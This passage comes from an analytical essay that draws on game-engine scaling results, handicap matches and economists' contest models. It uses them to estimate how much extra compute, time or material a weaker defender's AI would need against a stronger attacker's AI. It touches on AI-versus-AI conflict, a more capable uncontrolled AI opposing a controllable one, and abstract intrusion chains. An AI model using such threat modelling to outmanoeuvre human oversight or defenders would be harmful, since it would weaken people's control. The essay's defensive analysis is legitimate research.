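Neumann and Gros also measured how much a bigger network helps, after training every network until more compute would hardly have improved it. The exponent relating playing strength to network size was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network twice the size of its opponent would score about 65%.

But every program in this test examined the same number of positions per move, and a bigger network needs more computation for each position. When Neumann and Gros gave the programs equal compute per move, size helped much less, and the largest networks no longer followed the trend. A large model may lead by a wide margin when both sides have unlimited time, but by less when both must answer quickly on the same hardware.

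In these experiments, the best network size for a given training budget grew roughly as the 0.62 power of training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a network about four times as large. The original AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero networks were far smaller than the size this rule gives. If the rule holds for chess and Go, which is uncertain, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs in the same time by making the networks up to 100 times larger. This suggests that a rival with a smaller budget could offset part of its disadvantage by choosing a better network size.

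A larger network can even play worse than a smaller one. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained programs to play checkers and Oware. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks with different training settings achieved higher ratings, so the programs had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros trace the failure to the way these games end. Pieces leave the board during play, so many different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions appear very often in training, but they matter little because a search can easily find the right move in them. The largest Oware network first learned to evaluate opening positions and then got worse at it, while its evaluation of late positions kept improving. Smaller networks kept more of what they had learned about openings.

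Neumann and Gros suspect that changing targets cause the forgetting. As a program improves, the likely result of an opening position changes and the network has to relearn it, while the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. This explanation is tentative, and simply removing late positions from training did not solve the problem. They note that chess and Go do not narrow towards a few common endings in this way, so larger networks may be less prone to forgetting in those games.

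A failure of this kind would not directly affect the attacker in our scenario, because the attacker has the best system, and a larger network that played worse would not be the frontier system. But it weakens the case for using compute or model size as a substitute for measured ability, since the developer who spends the most may not have the strongest system.

### Go

Successive versions of Go programs have differed greatly in strength. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained entirely by self-play, beat that version by 100 games to none.

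A score of 100–0 sets only a lower limit on the rating gap. If the older program had a 3% chance of winning each game, it would still lose all 100 about one time in 20, so the score suggests a gap of at least 600 points. A chart from DeepMind (2017) puts the version that beat Lee at about 3700 and the final AlphaGo Zero at over 5000. With a gap that large, the older program would win less than one game in 1,700.

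AlphaGo Zero also used fewer chips. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips in one machine, while the version that beat Lee used 48 across several servers, according to TOP500's *Google Latest AlphaGo AI Program Crushes Its Predecessor*. Better training more than made up for having a twelfth as many chips.

The closer match was against AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. People could not beat either Master or AlphaGo Zero. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of its 100 games against Master and lost the other 11, TOP500 reports. That score corresponds to a gap of about 360 points, although with only 100 games the true figure could easily be 100 points higher or lower.

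KataGo, a free Go program, has a more detailed ladder. Its developers published ratings, based on tens of thousands of games, for networks from a training run that lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. The table covers versions of one design, a network with 40 blocks of layers. Each expected score is against the version in the row above.

| Days of self-play | Rating | Change | Expected score against the previous version |
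|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1406 | – | – |
| 64.5 | 1510 | +104 | 65% |
| 78 | 1554 | +44 | 56% |
| 96 | 1613 | +59 | 58% |
| 117 | 1687 | +74 | 60% |
| 129 | 1698 | +11 | 52% |
| 136.5 | 1680 | −18 | 47% |
| 145.5 | 1690 | +10 | 51% |
| 150 | 1788 | +98 | 64% |
| 157 | 1919 | +131 | 68% |

Most single steps are small enough for the older version to win a good share of games. The steps add up quickly, though, and the version from day 47 would score only about 5% against the one from day 157.

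The 44-point step in the third row equals the gain Stockfish announced for version 19. Draws are rare in Go, so the older network wins about 44 games in 100, whereas the older Stockfish gets a similar score mostly from draws.

Between days 47 and 117, the project's total use of graphics processors grew by a factor of about 2.9 and the rating rose by 281 points, or roughly 600 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is close to the figures for Hex. The comparison is rough because it follows one network through one run, but it suggests that the low exponents in Connect Four and Pentago do not hold for every game.

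The last rows of the table show that playing strength depends on more than compute. From day 117 to day 145.5, the 40-block network hardly improved while the developers tried several changes to its training, some using outside data. They then lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in response to each batch of games. The rating rose by 229 points in under two weeks, while total compute rose by less than 9%. At the slope measured for Hex, the same gain would require almost three times the compute.

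KataGo's training also became more efficient from one run to the next. Its developers estimate that the run after June 2019's learned 1.5 to 2 times more efficiently. The newer run passed the older one's final strength in about two weeks, while the older run had needed 19 days to reach it. A defender with less compute could therefore keep up by using better methods, or fall further behind if the attacker has them.

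On the small 9×9 board, KataGo's record looked more like a chess engine's. It played more than 100 games against other top programs on a public server and lost only one. Against its strongest opponents, it won close to half of its games and drew almost all the rest. A more aggressive version won more than half of its games against the same opponents but also lost a few more.

KataGo's current public training run began in November 2020 and uses computing power from volunteers. They had contributed more than 73 million training games and about 1.5 million rating games at the time of one count on KataGo's site.

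The newest networks' ratings need some caution, because a few lucky results can lift a network to the top of the list. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, lightvector explains that the site allows for this by subtracting twice the uncertainty from each network's rating and picking the network with the highest result as its strongest. Even so, another forum member noticed that the top-ranked network's rating had dropped considerably as more games came in. Anyone who measures the gap between the top two networks early on is likely to overstate it.

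### Are the gaps as wide against outsiders?

Every rating so far comes mostly from games between closely related versions of a program. Each new version learns by playing recent copies of itself, so it may become especially good at exploiting mistakes that those copies make and other programs do not. If so, it will beat its predecessor by a larger margin than its general improvement alone would produce, and the excess will accumulate over the ladder.

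In *leela-chess-weights*, dkappe compared Leela's early self-play ratings with its results against other chess engines. One version was about 5,900 points above random play on the self-play scale, but only about 2,900 points above it on the scale of the CCRL rating list. dkappe therefore halved the self-play gaps to bring the two scales into line.

If that correction is right, a 100-point gap in self-play shrinks to 50 points against outside opponents, and the stronger version's expected score falls from 64% to 57%. For a 400-point gap, it falls from 91% to 76%. The decisiveness exponent would also halve, since it is proportional to the rating gap.

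dkappe made the adjustment by eye, however, and described it as "close enough". Playing conditions may explain part of the difference, since rating lists usually give engines more time per move than self-play does, and longer thinking means more draws.

KataGo's developers also warn that their rating gaps may not carry over exactly to other programs, because the ratings come mainly from games against earlier networks in the same run. They guessed that Leela Zero, a rival Go program, would rate between 1250 and 1450 on their scale. The final KataGo network would score 98% against it if its rating were 1250 and 94% if it were 1450, so Leela Zero's share of the points could be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Even for two KataGo networks 400 points apart, the developers would not be surprised if the stronger one won somewhat more or less than ten games for each loss.

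Other checks have found no inflation. Jones worried that inconsistent results between Hex programs might have distorted his ladder, so he rated the programs again using only games against one of the best ones, with 64,000 games for each. The slope rose from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, whereas it would have fallen if the original ratings had been inflated. At 600 points the exponent is 1.5, and a program with twice its opponent's compute wins 74% of games. But the new ratings were noisier, and the reference opponent came from the same family as the programs being rated.

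Neumann and Gros tested their programs against opponents from outside the ladder. These were weaker versions of a program that plays Connect Four perfectly, made by adding different amounts of randomness to its choices. They then rated their own programs without using any games between those programs, and the exponent for network size was almost identical to the one from the original ladder. The test covers only one kind of outside opponent, since all the weakened versions shared the same underlying strategy, but it shows that self-play ratings need not be inflated.

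The evidence is mixed, and the clearest case of inflation comes from chess, the most complex of the games with such a check. For conflict between AI systems, the right correction would depend on whose system the defenders use. If they have last year's version of the attacker's own system, a ladder measures the contest directly, because it also compares versions of one system. If their system comes from another company, the ladder may overstate the attacker's advantage.

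A weaker program can also beat a much stronger one by exploiting a blind spot that doesn't show up in ratings based on ordinary games. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a nearly superhuman program that consistently lost to an opponent trained to attack it.

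## Handicap matches and the compensation a weaker side needs

When chess players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one often accepts a handicap, such as starting without a knight or playing with less time on the clock. The handicap that brings the score to 50% also measures the gap between them. Defenders who can't improve their AI system may still be able to give it more computers, time or material, so it helps to know how much of each would make up for a given gap.

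### Doubling the thinking time

The simplest time handicap puts the same engine on both sides and gives one copy twice as much time. *Doubling of time control*, by computer chess forum member fastgm, reports eight such matches with Komodo 9.3. Each match had 3,000 games from 1,500 openings, with each copy playing both colours.

| Seconds per move | Elo gain for the slower-playing copy | Its expected score | Exponent m |
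|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 against 0.2 | 144 | 70% | 1.20 |
| 0.8 against 0.4 | 133 | 68% | 1.10 |
| 1.6 against 0.8 | 112 | 66% | 0.93 |
| 3.2 against 1.6 | 101 | 64% | 0.84 |
| 6.3 against 3.2 | 93 | 63% | 0.77 |
| 12.5 against 6.3 | 73 | 60% | 0.61 |
| 25 against 12.5 | 59 | 58% | 0.49 |
| 50 against 25 | 51 | 57% | 0.42 |

The last column gives the decisiveness exponent for thinking time, which is the gain per doubling divided by 120 (a gap of 120 points is a strength ratio of two). Extra time helped about as much in very fast games as extra training compute did in Hex, but only about a third as much at 50 seconds a move.

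Each doubling of the time control let Komodo search a little under two half-moves deeper. This gain hardly changed from the first match to the last, but the extra depth changed fewer results. Another forum member, Ajedrecista, fitted a curve to the data and predicted that the next four doublings would add only 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. Laskos, in *Doubling of time control*, interpreted the figures as approaching a level where doubling gains nothing and every game is a draw, though he later withdrew some of his more general claims.

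Stronger engines gain less from extra time. Rebel13's *Time odds matches*, published in October 2021, compares eleven engines over four doublings. Three of them show the pattern:

| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws, first and last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | 39%, 44% |
| Stockfish 11 (3500) | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | 65%, 76% |
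| Stockfish 14 (3700) | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | 84%, 89% |

Draws explain most of the difference between the engines. With two seconds to its opponent's one, Fruit won about 48% of its games and lost 13%, or 3.6 wins for each loss. Stockfish 14 won about 13% and lost less than 3%, or roughly five wins for each loss. By that ratio, doubling the time helped Stockfish at least as much as it helped Fruit.

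In the matches with longer thinking times, the 16-second copy of Stockfish played only 1,000 games against four opponents. Still, the 8-second copy lost just 9% of its games against the 16-second copy. At this level of play, a defender with half the attacker's thinking time would rarely lose a game that starts from an even position.

In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass says that doubling an engine's speed usually gained about 70 points in the past but gains "almost 0" for today's top engines. This is a forum member's opinion, but it fits the trend in these tests, at least for games that start from balanced positions.

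### Making up for an older version

Extra time can also offset a real difference in quality. The Stockfish project matched version 14, from 2021, against version 17, from 2024, and gave the older version more time. Version 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, and the project played about 36,000 game pairs at each setting. The shares below are calculated from the results in *Useful data*.

| Openings | Version 14's time | Pairs won by version 14 | Level pairs | Pairs lost by version 14 |
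|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | equal | 0.4% | 62% | 38% |
| Balanced | 4 times | 1.2% | 87% | 12% |
| Balanced | 8 times | 2.0% | 92% | 6% |
| Sharp | equal | 0.5% | 15% | 85% |
| Sharp | 4 times | 6% | 39% | 55% |
| Sharp | 8 times | 12% | 49% | 39% |

From balanced openings, giving the older version eight times the thinking time cut its losses from 38% of pairs to 6%. It was still the weaker side and won almost no pairs, but this is close to full compensation for a defender that only has to survive. From sharp openings, it still lost more than three pairs for each one it won, even with the same extra time.

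The project also estimated that the older version would need about 6 times as much time as the newer one to match it in games of 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second a move, and about 16 times as much in the longer games. The figure of 16 is extrapolated, because the longer tests stopped at 8 times. In Stockfish's release announcement, the project used the lower figure, promising users of version 14 that the new version would analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

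The weaker engine needed a larger multiple of its opponent's thinking time in longer games, because the newer version also used its time better. This is surprising, since giving both sides more time narrows the Elo gap between them when games start from balanced openings. A coalition relying on a three-year-old system could not assume that a fixed multiple of the attacker's computing power would always be enough.

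Extra processors help an engine slightly less than extra time does. In an older Stockfish test, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, while eight processor threads with the original time added 179. Some of the work is lost in coordinating the threads. The project's extrapolations suggest the loss would be small even with hundreds of threads in games as long as a TCEC final.

### How much time would the runner-up need?

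Reckless lost the season 29 final by 59 to 41, a gap of 63 points, and Leela trailed by 53 points in season 28. If each doubling of time gains the weaker engine g points, the multiple it needs to close a gap of G points is

time multiple = 2^(G/g)

The result depends heavily on g, and nobody has published a value of g for these engines under tournament conditions. The table uses four values:

| Gain per doubling | Where the value comes from | Season 28 (53 points) | Season 29 (63 points) |
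|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Komodo 9.3, last doubling | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 40 | Stockfish 14 against 17, sharp openings, 60-second games | 2.5 times | 3.0 times |
| 24 | Stockfish 14, from 8 to 16 seconds a move | 4.6 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 | A guess at very long games | 39 times | 79 times |

The second row is the closest match to TCEC, which also uses sharp openings. It suggests that Reckless would have needed about three times as much time as Stockfish, or six hours instead of two.

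Counting game pairs gives a similar answer. The Stockfish project has a measure based on the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with a 2–0 pair counting double. It hardly depends on the openings. By this measure, Stockfish beat Leela by 60 points in season 28. In the 60-second tests, each of the first two doublings of time changed it by about 61 points, so Leela would have needed about twice the time to match Stockfish.

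Both estimates are probably too low. When the Stockfish tests went from 10-second games to 60-second games, the gain from each doubling of time fell from about 62 Elo points to 38. A TCEC game is more than a hundred times longer than a 60-second game and runs on a far more powerful computer. If the gain falls to 24 points, the runner-up would need about six times as much time to draw level. If it falls to 10 points, extra time could not realistically close the gap.

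### Extra material between engines

Material is a much less precise form of compensation between top engines, because even a small amount more than offsets the difference in strength. According to Stockfish's FAQ, its evaluations are scaled so that a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent in a 60-second game. If nearly all the other games are draws, the side with that advantage scores about 75%, equivalent to a rating gap of 191 points. Either of the last two runners-up could have made up its deficit with a starting advantage of less than a pawn.

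In the first half of the season 29 final, Reckless scored 74% of the points in games where it had the favoured side of the opening. It would have been the clear favourite if the organisers had given it that side in every game, so an edge perhaps half as large would have made the match even.

A larger rating gap can offset the loss of a whole piece. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman discussed games in which Stockfish 11 started without a knight and broke even with Arasan 22, an engine that CCRL rates at 3141. Another list puts Stockfish 11 at about 3500, so the knight made up for very roughly 350 points. Kaufman found it hard to believe that Arasan, rated nearly 300 points above Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, could only break even with an extra piece.

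The games used randomised openings, and Kaufman expected Arasan to do better from normal ones. Arasan also finished ahead when both sides had longer to think, though not by an impressive margin. The same amount of material is therefore worth more when there is more time to use it well.

In Go, the weaker player gets extra stones on the board before the game starts. One stone is a smaller handicap than one chess piece because the board has 361 points and a game can last hundreds of moves. A long game also gives the stronger player more chances to make up a deficit gradually. But in both Go and chess, the handicap that makes a match even must shrink as both players approach perfect play, because neither can then gain much by outplaying the other.

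### An amateur against Stockfish

Engines are so much stronger than people that a person needs a large handicap to win at all. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large by playing Stockfish 14 on the website Lichess at its highest level, where it searches for a second per move. titotal estimated their strength at about 1100 on the FIDE scale. If Stockfish is rated 3549, the Elo formula implies that titotal would win one in 1.3 million games without a handicap.

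| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's win rate | Rating gap the handicap made up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | about 50 | about 2% | about 1,800 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | about 2,450 |
| The queen | 10 | 90% | about 2,830 |

The last column is calculated with the Elo formula and is very approximate. Four games with two bishops are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. titotal also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all badly.

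titotal won by trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three), a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30, an advantage of 30%. If each side loses its bishops and knights, the remaining pieces are worth 27 and 18, and the advantage rises to 50%. There are also fewer pieces left with which Stockfish can set traps.

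Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook by this count, yet titotal won half the games when ahead by two bishops and hardly any when ahead by a rook. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game, which makes the opening effectively even. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. Defenders with a large reserve that takes a long time to mobilise could have the same problem.

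titotal took the result as evidence that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. A less capable but controllable AI system, working with people, might therefore defeat a more capable one. titotal did not claim that the chess figures carry over to a real conflict, where secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

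### What happens when the engine trains for the handicap

These games are a seriously flawed measure of the gap. Stockfish learned to play from positions where both sides have all their pieces, so titotal was playing it in a situation it had hardly been prepared for. An ordinary engine also evaluates moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts a queen down, it rates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one most likely to confuse a person.

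For games in which Leela starts with missing pieces, its developers first used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse as more pieces were removed. Without its bishops, the network played as if they were still on the board and neglected the weaknesses in its pawns. The developers then trained new networks specifically for these games, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes them as much stronger than ordinary Leela with Contempt.

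Two matches give a rough idea of how much stronger a specially trained version of Leela is than an ordinary one when playing without a knight. In March 2024 an ordinary Leela network with Contempt gave this handicap to the grandmaster David Navara, who won six games, lost two and drew two. In December the specially trained version gave the same handicap to Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports.

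Leela's score rose from 30% to 68%, a gain of about 280 rating points. In the games where the grandmaster had three minutes plus two seconds a move, it rose from 25% to 80%, a gain of about 430 points. The matches were short and against different opponents, so the true effect could be well outside this range. The Leela developers estimate that each point of material is worth about 70 rating points in these games. At that rate, even the smaller gain is worth about four points of material, more than the missing knight.

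The effect looks even larger for queen handicaps. The developers rate Leela without a queen at 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the human has. Against an opponent rated 2000, a player rated 1100 would score less than 1%, and a player rated 1600, titotal's Lichess rating for longer games, would score about 9%. But titotal won 90% of games against Stockfish when it played without a queen. Some of the difference may come from time limits and mismatched rating scales, but most must come from the way the engine plays.

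A trained Leela avoids even trades, so the human can't use the strategy that worked for titotal. It often heads for closed or very complicated positions and waits for mistakes. M ANSARI, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, found an ordinary Stockfish quite easy to beat with a queen's advantage, but found the trained Leela ridiculously difficult in one-minute games.

Some of this skill may work only against people, but Kaufman (2025) argued in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that avoiding trades is right against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his team's tests against a program that had learned from human games, the trained versions gave handicaps far more successfully than any normal engine. He thought the advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear.

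An attacker that expected to start with fewer resources could prepare for that too. Handicap games against an engine that hasn't prepared to play with less material therefore overstate how much a given material advantage helps the defender.

### Grandmasters with an extra knight, rook or queen

The trained versions of Leela play on Lichess and had completed more than a million games by December 2025. The table gives the main results against strong players in 2025 and 2026.

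| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmasters in the world top 50, about 180 games | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7–8% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 16 games | Blitz | 13% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 8 games | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 56% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 59 games | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 25% |
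| Rook | Nakamura, 14 games | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 32% |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, 31 games | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 29% |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 34 points | 3 minutes + 1 second | 59% |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute each) | 50% |

In blitz, an extra knight is nowhere near enough compensation for even the best grandmasters. As of Kaufman's reply to M ANSARI in April 2025, the top-50 players in the first row had won no games and drawn about 15%. An extra rook helped Nakamura less than he expected, although he also moved first in eight of the 14 games. He won two, drew five and lost seven.

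The most recent result is for a handicap in which Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge with a prize of $300 for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, won it in March 2026 by 20 to 14. Felix Xie, an international master (one title below grandmaster), lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to an even score. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average. This version used a network trained for rook handicaps instead of one trained for this handicap, so a more specialised Leela might have done better.

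More time helps human players a great deal. Benjamin, rated 2473, won his match at the slow time limit with two wins, one loss and five draws, although Leela's developers improved the engine a month later. At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, players had 90 minutes while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracies above 90%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games a rook handicap makes an even match for a player rated about 2400, and a knight handicap for one rated about 2600.

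With the rook handicap, Leela performed about 600 points worse at the slow time limit in Jerusalem than in blitz. The slow limit gives the human about 24 times as long for a 60-move game, so each doubling of the human's time was worth about 130 points. Stockfish 14 gained less than a third as much from a doubling against version 17 in 60-second games. People apparently play much further below their best when rushed, and they would lose much of their advantage in a conflict that moved too fast for them to think.

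Some weaker players did surprisingly well by playing only for a draw. In the thread that Kaufman started, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, with a Lichess rating of about 2080, described 14 blitz games he played against Leela with a rook handicap. He won none but drew five, as many as Nakamura drew in his match. In the drawn games he posted, he locked the pawns so that neither side could make progress, then moved his king back and forth. This is encouraging for a defender that needs only to avoid losing, but Leela's developers note that it readily accepts a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. An attacker with no reason to accept a draw might keep looking for a way to break through.

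### The engine gap and the human gap side by side

Comparing the two gaps in Elo points requires a rating for engines on the human scale, and no reliable one exists. Engine and human ratings are on separate scales, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough guide. Stockfish's FAQ calls it almost impossible to rate the engine on the human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

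Matches between humans and engines could once measure the gap in strength directly. Grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela running on a modest graphics card, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. That score implies a gap of about 400 rating points, and engines have improved greatly since.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating today at 3700, which is 818 points above the human record of 2882. With that gap, the record holder would score about one point in every 111 games. The handicap results are roughly consistent with this gap. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around international master level, and less for weaker players. A top grandmaster given a knight and plenty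 of time should therefore be at least an even match for the engine, which agrees with Leela's estimate of 2600 for the break-even rating.

The table uses Stockfish and Reckless for the engine gap. The material in the last column comes from matches against trained versions of Leela, but the rating gap is for Stockfish.

| | Best engine against the runner-up | Best engine against a top human |
|---|---|---|
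| Elo gap | 63 | About 820, across two different scales |
| Expected score of the weaker side without a handicap | 41% | About 1% |
| Compensation needed in thinking time | At least 3 times, possibly 6 times or more | Slow play against an engine at blitz speed is not enough by itself |
| Compensation needed in material | Less than a pawn | About a knight in slow games, and more than a rook in blitz |

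## Models that carry game results over to conflict

Wars can't be replayed thousands of times as engine matches can, so economists who study conflict start from a contest success function, a formula that converts the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies such formulas to battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. The most common one is the playing-strength formula in different notation, so it is a natural way to apply game results to conflict.

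### Resources and odds

The economist Gordon Tullock used the formula in 1980 for interest groups that spend money to win a favour from the government. If two sides commit resources C1 and C2, their odds are

p1/p2 = (C1/C2)^m

If we define the playing strength of a side with resources C as γ = C^m, its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total, as before. The exponent m, called the decisiveness exponent, was 1.25 for training compute in Hex. A resource ratio of C1/C2 converts into a rating gap of 400·m·log10(C1/C2) points.

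The weaker side's chance of winning depends heavily on m:

| m | With half the opponent's resources | With 90% of the opponent's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 49% |
| 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |
| Infinite | 0% | 0% |

When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources. When m is below 1, the poorer side wins more than its share, so *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls these contests "poor-rewarding". It calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding". Hex is rich-rewarding, while Connect Four and Pentago, with m at 0.55, are poor-rewarding.

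A higher exponent m also means that luck matters less. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) explain in *Technologies of Conflict* that the result approaches a coin toss as m falls towards zero, and that the side with more resources becomes certain to win as m grows without limit.

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) shows that the formula follows from a few assumptions, mainly that third parties don't affect the odds between two contestants and that multiplying both sides' resources by the same factor doesn't change the odds. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a plausible mechanism, a research contest in which each firm pays for a number of independent experiments and the firm with the best result wins. This produces the ratio formula with m equal to 1, and it is essentially Christiano's explanation for the Hex results.

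Real conflicts may not satisfy these assumptions. Allies, for instance, can change the odds between two sides by helping one of them.

Some versions of the formula allow for draws, which matter if a draw counts as a successful defence. In one version that Jia and colleagues describe, the draw has a fixed number of lottery tickets. If each side holds one ticket and the draw holds one, a third of contests are drawn. If each side holds ten, only 5% are. Chess engines instead draw more often as they improve, so a conflict model with this kind of draw would not reproduce the engine results.

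### Ratios or differences

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k·(C2 − C1)))

Here k sets how much each unit of difference in resources counts. The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with resources in place of ratings. Jia and Skaperdas point out that using the logarithm of resources in the difference form gives the ratio form. The difference form is therefore right if each extra unit of resources adds the same number of rating points, and the ratio form is right if each doubling does.

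The self-play ladders favour the ratio form for training compute, at least until programs approach perfect play. But the two forms can give a weaker side very different prospects, as this comparison with m = 1 and k = 0.02 shows:

| Weaker side's resources | Stronger side's resources | Weaker side's chance, ratio form | Weaker side's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 12% |
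| 50 | 100 | 33% | 27% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 0.005% |
| 950 | 1,000 | 49% | 27% |

Under the ratio form, the chance that a defender with half the attacker's resources wins does not depend on how large both sides are. Under the difference form, the defender's chance falls almost to zero when both sides grow tenfold, because the absolute gap between them also grows tenfold.

Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing can still keep part of the prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of resources and the second commits none, yet the second keeps 6.7% of the prize. This makes sense if even an unopposed winner would struggle to find and seize everything. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to any opponent that commits something, so committing nothing is never the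 best choice.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. A defender with computers that the attacker cannot reach would have such a refuge.

The forms also differ in when reinforcements help most. Under the difference form, an extra unit helps most when the sides are equal. Under the ratio form with m = 3, it helps most when a side has about 79% of its opponent's resources. Hirshleifer thought the difference form was closer to military experience, where going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain. Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, makes a similar point about the ratio form.

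Data from real battles have not established whether the ratio form or the difference form is more realistic. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, saw no consensus on the question and compared the two forms using battles from the seventeenth century and the Second World War. According to Jia and Skaperdas, Hwang found that the ratio form fit the seventeenth-century wars. The Second World War records in the main data set contain only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so they cannot be used to test the difference form.

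The same survey describes a study by Rotte and Schmidt of what helped attackers win battles from 1600 onwards. An attacker with better leadership was about 45 percentage points more likely to win. Raising the force ratio by one, for example from two-to-one to three-to-one, added only about 5 points, and better technology had no clear effect. The historians who scored leadership knew who had won, so their scores may exaggerate its importance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one input, such as the strength of an AI system, as the whole of a side's strength.

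### Long contests

The formulas so far describe one contest, but a conflict may consist of many. Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each game and there are no draws. This corresponds to a gap of about 70 rating points, slightly more than Stockfish's lead over Reckless in the season 29 final. The stronger side then wins a best-of-9 match about 73% of the time and a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time.

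| Chance of winning one game | Best of 9 | Best of 25 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 55% | 62% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 73% | 85% | 98% |

The stronger side would need a lead of about 675 points, instead of 70, to have a 98% chance of winning a single game. A modest lead can therefore be nearly decisive in a long contest, though a very small one leaves the outcome very uncertain even over 101 games.

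Extra luck weakens this effect. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), which analyses conflicts made up of many battles, models the extra luck by mixing the usual formula with a fair coin toss. If a coin toss decided half the games, the stronger side's chance of winning each game would fall from 60% to 55%, and its chance of winning the best-of-101 match would fall from 98% to 84%.

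A weaker defender would usually prefer one short contest to a long series, unless it only has to survive until help arrives. A surprise attack that succeeds or fails in an hour might resemble a single game, while years of attempts by two AI systems to infiltrate each other's computers might resemble a long series.

### Many fronts

In a best-of-101 match, the weaker side can lose 50 games and still win. A defender may not have that luxury if it must protect several things at once and the loss of any one is a disaster. If it holds each of ten fronts with probability 0.9, and the results are independent, its chance of holding all ten is

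0.9^10 = 0.35

The defender needs a 93.3% chance of holding each front to have an even chance of holding all ten. If the defender has no built-in advantage, that requires a lead of about 460 rating points on every front. A 90% chance of holding all ten requires almost 99% on each, or a lead of about 790 points.

The attacker can also choose where to concentrate. Suppose both sides have equal resources, but the defender divides its own equally among ten fronts while the attacker puts everything into one. The attacker then has a ten-to-one advantage on that front. Its chance of winning there is 91% if m is 1, and still 78% if m is only 0.55. If the defender can see the attack coming and move its resources in time, the contest is even again, so good surveillance could help the defender more than a large improvement in its AI.

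Having many fronts helps the defender when the attacker must win them all. For example, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of ten separate backups will destroy all ten only 35% of the time.

### Chains of steps

An attack may also require a series of steps, each depending on the one before. An intruder might need to enter a network, gain an administrator's access, find the right machine, take control of it and avoid detection throughout. With a 70% chance of succeeding at each step, the intruder completes all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%.

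If the attacker can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, its chance becomes

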